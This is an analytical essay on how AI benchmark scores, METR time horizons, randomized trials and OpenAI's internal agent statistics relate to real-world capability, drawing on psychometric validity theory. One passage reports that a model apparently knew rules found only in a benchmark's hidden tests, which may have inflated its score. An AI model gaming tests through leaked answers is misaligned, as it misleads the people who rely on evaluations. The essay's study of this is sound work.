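OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, so comparing it with the 20.6% would wrongly suggest that success more than tripled in about three months. The closest earlier figure, 54.8%, isn't fully comparable either, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which are 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent* (2026). On this later version, also with partial credit, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, which is 2.4 points below Astra.

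The choice between the two rules also changes the shape of a trend. Suppose every task has 27 checkpoints and a model has the same independent chance of passing each:

| Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 76% |

The same improvement looks like a gain of 9 points under one scoring rule and 70 under the other. Real checkpoints are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.8, with 54.8% partial credit, would almost never complete a task, but it completed a fifth of them. Full completion still tends to rise late and fast, so a forecaster who looks only at that score will underestimate early progress.

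Which model ranks higher can even depend on the rules. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 for partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but lower for full completion (13.0% against 18.2%). Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it could take several actions per step, but only 13.9% when it was limited to one. Its partial credit hardly changed.

A fixed limit on turns can also exaggerate progress by cutting off the older, less efficient model. On the recent ExploitBench vulnerabilities, OpenAI reports a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but says in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held the model back and that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is seven times the first score and 3.4 times the second. Astra used far fewer tokens (pieces of text), so the limit probably affected it less.

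### When a bias changes the growth rate

Suppose the measured value of some ability is $c$ times the true value, and $c$ changes from $c_0$ to $c_1$ between two dates. Then

$$\text{measured growth} = \text{true growth} \times \frac{c_1}{c_0}$$

If $c$ stays the same, it cancels out, so a constant error in METR's human times doesn't change the doubling time. But the effect of a constant fault can still change. In the earlier example, the same 10% of tasks was unsolvable throughout, but this distorted the results more as scores approached 90%.

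*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination distorts the apparent rate of progress. Wu and colleagues found a case where it may make progress look too slow. They identified contaminated tasks by checking whether a model had seen a project's code and whether the fix was already in that code before the model's training data ended. Without these tasks, success rates on the programming benchmarks fell by about 40% for models from 2023 but by only 5% for those from 2025. If the reported scores were 20% and 80%, for example, the corrected ones would be 12% and 76%, so success would have grown more than sixfold rather than fourfold.

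A likely reason is that a leaked fix helps most when the model couldn't have found it alone. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Both findings can be right, because once a model solves nearly all the sound tasks, it can gain more points only on the faulty ones, where knowing the original fix helps a lot.

Leaks can also grow from one model to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether models mention rules that appear only in the hidden tests of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on only one. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro could list the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the instructions don't mention any. If knowing such rules helped K3.1 Pro pass, the difference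 between the two models' scores overstates how much it improved.

If leaked answers inflate only the newest model's result, they change the doubling time less when the trend covers a longer period. When Barry counted only the private tasks in METR's data, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7.2. He doubts that leaks caused the drop. If they caused all of it and older models had no such advantage, the doubling time over the year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour, would be 4.2 months instead of 3.3. Measured from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, it would be 6.1 months instead of 5.8.

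## AI on real work in trials and company records

Repairing a benchmark makes its scores more accurate, but they can support a forecast about jobs only if they also predict success at work. Researchers have tested this with randomised trials and with statistics on software projects, and in September 2026 OpenAI began to publish figures on its own agents' performance. The trials are best at separating the effect of AI from other causes, but their clearest results come from models that are now old. OpenAI's figures cover recent models, but outsiders can't check them, and many depend on an AI's judgment.

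### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

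Randomly assigning tasks rather than people to the two conditions helps in such a small trial. If eight programmers had used AI and the other eight had not, one unusually slow person could have changed the result. Because the programmers worked both with and without AI, differences in skill largely cancelled out.

The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their misjudgment is a good reason to distrust staff surveys about productivity, such as the informal polls at Anthropic.

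The slowdown is compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon, because the programmers in the trial knew their code extremely well and had to meet their projects' standards, unlike the people METR timed for its benchmark. A model may pass an automatic test on a one-hour task, yet an expert may still spend more time prompting it, waiting for it and correcting its work than it saves. The trial can't show what happens with beginners, unfamiliar code or later models.

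### Why the follow-up trial became unreliable

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says the new data suggest that recent models materially speed up developers. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about programmers today. But METR also concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a programmer has two kinds of task that each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts the first kind to 8 hours and the second to 4, so the average saving is 40%. If the programmer keeps the second kind out of the trial, the measured saving is only 20%. Because of this bias, which grows as AI becomes more useful, METR thinks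 the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in the raw data.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. If a programmer supervises three agents working at the same time, and each takes two hours on a task that would also have taken two hours without AI, the trial finds no speed-up even though the programmer finished three times as much work.

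Once people refuse to do parts of their job without AI, a randomised trial can't easily measure AI's effect on the whole job, though it can still measure the effect on tasks for which they accept random assignment. METR is now exploring other methods, including automatic analysis of transcripts of coding agents' sessions.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In a second randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only internet access. Of the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

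These percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the two groups differed by one person. Even if language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the effect, so the result rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could be chance.

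When the trial ran, language models already scored well on written biology tests, so someone who had seen only those scores might have expected novices using the models to do much better than they did. Written tests don't measure whether a beginner knows what to ask, notices a mistake or has steady hands. Forecasts about AI in the laboratory therefore need trials like this one that use current models and enough participants to detect a moderate benefit.

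### More code but few more finished products

Observational studies are much larger than these trials. Researchers compare developers or projects that use AI with others that don't, or with the same ones before they started using it. He et al. studied 802 developers and found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

The design can't fully separate the effect of AI from the reasons people had for using it. For example, developers may adopt an agent when they start a busy new project. Pull requests are also an uncertain measure of work. If an agent splits one change into two, the count doubles but the software is the same, and a colleague still has to review both.

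Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of new software versions by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be right. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

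$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, coding 2.8 times as fast makes releases only 1.3 times as frequent. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. Much of the extra code may also have had little value, or the releases may follow later. In any of these cases, a benchmark that perfectly predicted how much code AI writes could still badly overestimate how much useful software people get.

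In research too, agents can carry out the work without producing a good result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same outcome.

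The agents could not have memorised the answers because the papers were unpublished. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges may have favoured their own approach to the question. The study is best read as showing that engineering skill, which benchmarks measure well, isn't enough for good research. This is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment.

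### How OpenAI measures its agents

OpenAI's data come closer than any of these studies to testing time horizons on real work, because they sort tasks by how long a person would need. The tasks are requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents, rather than a fixed set of test tasks. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its records cover most but not all use of the agents.

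In the September report, an AI agent classified the sessions, estimating how long a human would need for each task and judging whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and dropped points from its chart of success over time if they were based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

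The report of 18 November uses an updated method and counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore improved considerably in seven months, and more so on the longer tasks. But the figures depend on the AI classifier's estimates of how long the work would take a human, and in most cases no human did it. Any one-hour tasks mistaken for six-hour ones would raise the success rate in the upper band, and any long tasks mistaken for short ones would reduce it in the lower band. Random errors would thus make the two bands look more alike than they are.

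Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also change the measured success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 35 were uncertain. The success rate among the clear cases is 46%, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The uncertain cases are probably not a random selection, because the value of an analysis may stay unclear for weeks, whereas a bug fix either works or doesn't.

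An agent can also do poor work in a session where no one intervenes, which makes agents look better than they are. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. But a researcher may also step in out of habit when the agent would have finished alone, which makes agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's success rates don't show which effect is larger.

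### Large differences between kinds of work

The rates vary widely around the average. The table combines rates from OpenAI's report with others from TechRadar and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
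| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models for their users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the highest and lowest estimated success rates for coding agents cover 1 August to 18 October. Some rows are broad categories and others specific tasks, so they may overlap.

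Benchmarks test programming more thoroughly than any other skill, yet agents here do worst on kinds of work that are mostly programming. Part of the reason may be that these tasks are longer. If checking on a training run usually takes less work than writing new serving code, agents would succeed at it more often even if they were equally skilled at both. But serving code also has to fit into a large existing system and run fast under heavy use, and few programming benchmarks test for that.

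The spread in success rates also affects the trend. Suppose researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code. At the success rates in the table, the average would be 52%. If monitoring later made up three-quarters of the requests, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

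Other records from OpenAI don't depend on the classifier. Researchers have been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other channel with human helpers where questions have increased to make up for the drop. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This fits the 72% success rate for technical questions, because people rarely stop asking their colleagues for help unless they have found something that works about as well.

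Spending gives further evidence that the agents are useful. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae reports that agents also worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But EconoTimes lists other possible causes of the rise in spending, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in the harness.

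OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. These answers may be unreliable because the questions were hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged the effect of AI even on work they had just finished.

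The same staff still attribute most of the important ideas to people. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited humans with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the report, some described developing ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models.

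The pace of OpenAI's progress hasn't risen nearly as fast as its use of agents. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for the best models on Epoch AI's version. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the small difference may mean nothing, and much of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected released models. Still, the comparison suggests that a large number of completed tasks doesn't imply an equally large increase in the speed of research.

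### Naam's comparison with inferred time horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his case against the best-known charts of AI progress on the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For OpenAI, he puts that length at about 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in the agents' tools.

Google DeepMind published a chart very similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. From it, Naam gets an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving. It is useful mainly because data from a second company, with different models and staff, give a figure of the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's.

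For comparison, Naam converts newer models' ECI scores to 80% horizons, counting every five points as one doubling. This gives horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, respectively. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' bias towards tasks that software can score. The political writer Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart against a critic who had argued that exponential trends in METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench suggest very short timelines. The chart can support Hanania's argument only if the gap is real and isn't closing quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI at work would be only a year and a half behind the benchmarks.

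### How much of the gap is real

Naam's 33-fold gap uses time horizons that nobody measured. The longest measured horizon he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But that model is older than the ones OpenAI used in October, so the gap for current models should be larger than 15-fold.

The inferred values also don't look far off on METR's own scale. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to the working week in November's press reports. Replacing inferred horizons with measured ones would therefore probably narrow the gap but leave most of it.

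Whose times are being compared matters more, because OpenAI's researchers, unlike METR's contractors, work with code they know. Naam concedes that an expert in a particular field may need as little as a tenth of the time METR uses. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take one of METR's contractors 160 minutes. If the factor is ten, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings. If OpenAI's researchers are only three times faster, the gaps are still 11-fold and 14-fold.

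This correction applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an insider would need. If it estimates the time for a generic skilled programmer, its scale is already close to METR's and the gap stays near its original size. OpenAI could find out which fairly easily by timing some of its own researchers and outside contractors on a random sample of the tasks.

Using an 80% threshold also makes the gap sensitive to faulty requests. Suppose 10% of real requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed on 89% of the sound ones, and with a typical success curve it can do this only on tasks about a third as long. If more than 20% of requests were faulty, no task would be short enough, and the 80% horizon wouldn't exist. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, so this problem affects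 its horizons much less. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for faulty requests but doesn't mention adjusting Google's.

An employer who wants to know how often an agent will deliver should include faulty requests, since they are part of real work. But a test of whether the model is as capable as METR's chart implies should exclude them, because a human expert would also fail at an impossible task.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that is right, real work isn't just a year or two behind. The four success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check over a longer period. If we place all tasks at the middle of their band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month, we get these horizons:

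| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The 80% horizon for October happens to match Naam's, though his includes corrections that these four rates do not. The 50% horizon of agents at OpenAI grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark trend, but their 80% horizon hardly grew. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon.

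The slow growth of the 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the success rate for 4–8 hour tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and its doubling time would be six months instead of 18. A slightly worse result would have made progress look three times as fast because the calculation fits a line to tasks of several hours and extends it to tasks of a few minutes. Naam's estimate may be more stable if it uses success rates on short tasks directly, but classifier errors affect those rates too.

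Changes in which tasks people delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that in March 90% of the tasks in the 2–4 hour band were routine, and agents succeeded at 25% of those and 5% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 23%. Suppose also that by October half the tasks were hard, and agents succeeded at 67% of the routine ones and 25% of the hard ones. The overall rate would have doubled to 46%, the figure OpenAI reported, while the success rate would have risen about 2.7 times on routine tasks and five times on hard ones.

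The bias could equally be in the opposite direction, since researchers also learn which requests agents handle well and may stop making the others. OpenAI could check by keeping a random sample of the March requests and running each new model on them with the same tools. The sample would be a benchmark made of real work, and success on it would rise only if the agents had improved.

Until OpenAI or another company does this, the 50% figures are the better guide to growth, because they are closer to the task lengths that OpenAI measured. Based on these figures, agents at OpenAI seem to be improving almost as quickly as the benchmarks imply, but from a much lower level. Using the press figure of 40 hours for the best models, the gap between the benchmarks and OpenAI's agents at 50% is about 18-fold. If insiders are three times as fast as METR's contractors, a sixfold gap remains. The agents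 would then be about nine months behind the benchmark trend if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 13 months behind if it doubles every five.

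## What a sound test of general capability requires

OpenAI's success rates and METR's time horizons are hard to compare because neither organisation designed its measure to predict the other's. Psychologists have debated the meaning of test scores for about a century, and much of what they worked out also applies to language models.

### What validity means

Psychologists use the word "construct" for a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a tester can show that a score reflects such a trait. Some tests don't need such evidence. An employer who cares only about later job performance can check whether the scores predict it, and a teacher can list the words pupils should be able to spell and test a sample of them. A test of anxiety can't be checked in either way, because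 no single outcome shows how anxious a person is and no list of tasks defines anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl's solution is a nomological network, a set of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends, and patients with an anxiety disorder should score higher than healthy people. If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate with career goals. Correlations that the theory predicts and the data confirm are convergent evidence, and a lack of correlation with things the theory says are unrelated is discriminant evidence.

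Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out important parts of the construct or because scores also depend on something outside it. For example, difficult wording in a science exam lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science. A sight-reading test overstates a musician's skill if the musician already knows the piece, and benchmark contamination inflates a model's score in the same way.

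*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) treats the interpretation of a test score as an argument that leads from the score to a conclusion or a decision. The tester writes down every step and assumption, then collects evidence on the doubtful ones. Kane objected that existing guidance explained how to collect evidence but not which evidence a given claim needed, so testers could choose whatever was easiest to get. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) develops the same approach, in which more ambitious claims need more support. For example, the claim that GPT-5 solved 70% of METR's tasks needs little more than correct scoring, while the claim that AI will soon do month-long software projects also needs evidence about the measurement scale, the growth curve, the causes of progress and whether test performance carries over to real work.

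According to *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), American professional standards for testing now define validity in terms of both the interpretation and the use of test scores. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another.

### How the theories apply to language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) wants researchers to follow Cronbach and Meehl. To test reasoning, they would first list the narrow tasks that belong to it, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. They would then build a benchmark for each task, run many models and check whether the scores correlate as predicted. Freiesleben suggests starting with the relations in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which good reasoning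 goes with good working memory. He admits that the theory may not fit language models, but readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben points out that the advice is easier to follow with language models, because researchers can give the same model hundreds of tests, which few people would sit through.

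Newer and larger language models tend to score higher on every test, so it is very hard to find discriminant evidence (evidence that two tests measure different abilities) by comparing models. A developer could look for it by training two copies of one model and giving one of them extra programming practice. If that copy improved at programming but not at giving advice, the two abilities would be at least partly separate, even if they correlate strongly across models.

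Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, instead start from Kane and ask what must be true for a particular conclusion to follow from a score. Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how good a model is. This is a problem for forecasters, because a ranking can show progress, but a growth rate depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

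The two papers differ on where to begin. Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach leaves too vague what the test measures, which matters when nobody agrees on what reasoning means for a language model. But he considers the approaches complementary, and he co-wrote the paper that uses Kane's. Kane's approach is the better starting point for forecasts, because a forecast is a specific claim with steps that can be checked. A claim about "general capability" also requires a definition of which abilities the term covers, and that requires something like a network.

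*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) identifies a further problem with applying Kane's approach to AI. Different teams produce the evidence in separate studies, and someone else later assembles it into an argument, so two studies can seem to connect when they don't. For example, METR measures horizons in hours of a contractor's work, while OpenAI may measure them in hours of an insider's work. A forecaster who moves from one to the other needs a conversion that neither study provides.

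### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The researchers filtered 46,114 articles using keywords and a language model, then assigned the remaining articles to 29 experts, who recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its developers concluded. Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

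| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that they measure it | 53.4% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or report uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe a likely reason in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Social scientists define a loose idea explicitly before they build a test, but machine-learning researchers tend to skip that step.

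Convenience also influenced the choice of tasks. In 12.3% of benchmarks, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% partly relied on such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

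Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers: define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use proper statistics, analyse the models' errors and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid for measuring that subject. Its developers also present it as a test of reasoning, which is a broader claim. The problems require reading comprehension as well as logic, so Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes to the score.

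The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it omits many of the tests used in today's forecasts. Its percentages may not apply to those tests.

### Which tasks the test should contain

METR's trend became steeper when METR changed its tasks, and nobody can tell which version is more accurate without knowing what the tasks should represent. A sound test therefore needs a defined population of tasks from which its developers draw at random. For general capability, the population could be all paid work that people do on a computer, divided by occupation and sampled in proportion to hours worked. Such a test would leave out a great deal, but readers would know what it excluded.

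Random sampling would also prevent developers from favouring tasks that models are about to master, and it would let them calculate a margin of error. If a model solves half of 400 randomly drawn tasks, its success rate on the whole population is between about 45% and 55%, with 95% confidence. Developers cannot make this calculation if they chose the tasks for being interesting or easy to score.

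The difficulty of the tasks has to extend well above and below what current models can do, or the test will saturate as METR's first suite did. Under the logistic curve that METR and Epoch AI use, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task at 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. A team would need about five times as many tasks at 95% as at 50% to measure a model equally precisely, and about 25 times as many at 99%. Very hard tasks give little information today for the same reason, but they will be needed for later models. Developers should have people solve them first, since otherwise a broken task looks the same as a difficult one. Easy tasks keep older models on the scale and catch careless mistakes by new ones.

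Some tasks should not be scored automatically. METR's November update found models weaker at work that requires judgment, which a test with only automatic scoring would have missed. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa adds that AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that software can score. A benchmark developer would therefore have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real performance, which is hard. Among the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some scores and only 13.0% used human ratings.

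Human ratings are useful only if the judges mostly agree, so at least two people should rate each result separately, without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement because judges sometimes agree by luck. One common correction, for a question with $k$ possible answers, is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A value of 0 means the judges agreed no more often than if they had answered at random, and 1 means they always agreed. Bean and colleagues checked their own reviewers this way and got an average of 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time. Judging errors also hide some of the progress near the top of the scale. If judges get one result in ten wrong at random, a model that improves from 90% to 99% appears to improve only from 82% to 89%.

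A general test also needs tasks that involve other people. METR's suite has no tasks in which the model and a person go back and forth, and Kwa says this leaves no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. The AI might need as much feedback from a manager as a human employee does, or none at all. A test could include a client who changes the goal halfway through and a colleague who knows something important but mentions it only when asked.

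Human partners are expensive and differ in how helpful they are. A team could assign them to models at random and also have them work with human contractors, which would show how much of the result is due to the partner. A language model playing the client would be cheaper and more consistent, but it may be easier for models to work with than a real person. The team could check this by repeating some tasks with people.

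### How many tasks high reliability needs

According to METR's note, some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. An employer can learn very little about whether an AI is reliable enough for such work from a test that reports only a 50% horizon. But measuring high reliability requires many tasks.

Suppose a model attempts $n$ independent tasks and fails none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

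$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 tasks, the limit is 1%, so a model that passes all 300 could still fail one task in every hundred.

| Tasks | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

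Even a very good model would often fail a test of this size. If its true failure rate were 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

METR's note also puts the number at about 300, which is how many very different tasks METR would need in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in total. If four people attempted each of 300 eight-hour tasks, timing that one range would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work.

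Repeating tasks doesn't solve the problem. Six runs on each of 50 tasks make 300 attempts, but models tend to either always solve a task or always fail it, so the attempts would be closer to 50 independent observations. Even if the model never failed, a failure rate of up to 5.8% would remain plausible. METR's note requires diverse tasks for a similar reason, since a narrow set may leave out the kind of task the model fails in actual use.

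Faulty tasks are an even stricter limit on measuring a 99% horizon. Kwa writes that far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be broken or mislabelled. If 2% were, a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Even if only 1% were faulty, a perfect model would have just a 5% chance of passing all of 300 tasks. An audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 16% of its tasks.

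Developers could have experts examine every task that a model fails and remove the faulty ones, but the experts should also examine a random sample of the tasks that it passes. Otherwise they would correct the errors that lower scores and leave the ones that raise them.

An easier goal is to test for 95% reliability, which takes only about 60 tasks without a failure in each range. That would be more informative than METR's 80% horizon, which depends partly on how the model does on much longer tasks. Kwa explains that METR's curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, and he recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks.

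### What to publish with the score

Cronbach and Meehl mention a US Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Two sailors with the same score might have needed quite different training. Averages of AI benchmarks have the same problem, and the evidence for a single general factor is too weak to justify ignoring that problem. Developers should therefore publish a separate score for each ability, with a margin of error, alongside any average. Forecasters could then see whether a rising average came from broad improvement or only from gains in programming.

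Evaluators should also report the harness and budget with the score, since the harness alone can change it as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in the harness can be a problem even in a simple test like GSM8K. Its developers gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't hide its reasoning, but another team might leave the calculator out. Bean and colleagues would build this help into the benchmark by letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates.

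When testing agents, developers should run each model at several budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the highest budget, the budget is limiting its score, and comparing it with a more efficient model is unfair. Published guidance is of limited help here. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations on AI evaluation from 52 studies and found agreement that reporting is weak, but it didn't cover agent testing.

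Human baselines must be comparable from task to task. According to METR's note, different conventions for timing people could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For instance, using the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise average task times by about 25%. That is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. Using the same convention for every task does little harm, but switching conventions between short and long tasks would distort the trend.

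Developers should therefore state who the people were, what tools they had and how much they earned for succeeding. They should also publish the failed attempts. METR leaves these out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This is sensible, but other researchers need to see the failures to check the decision.

### Whether scores predict outcomes

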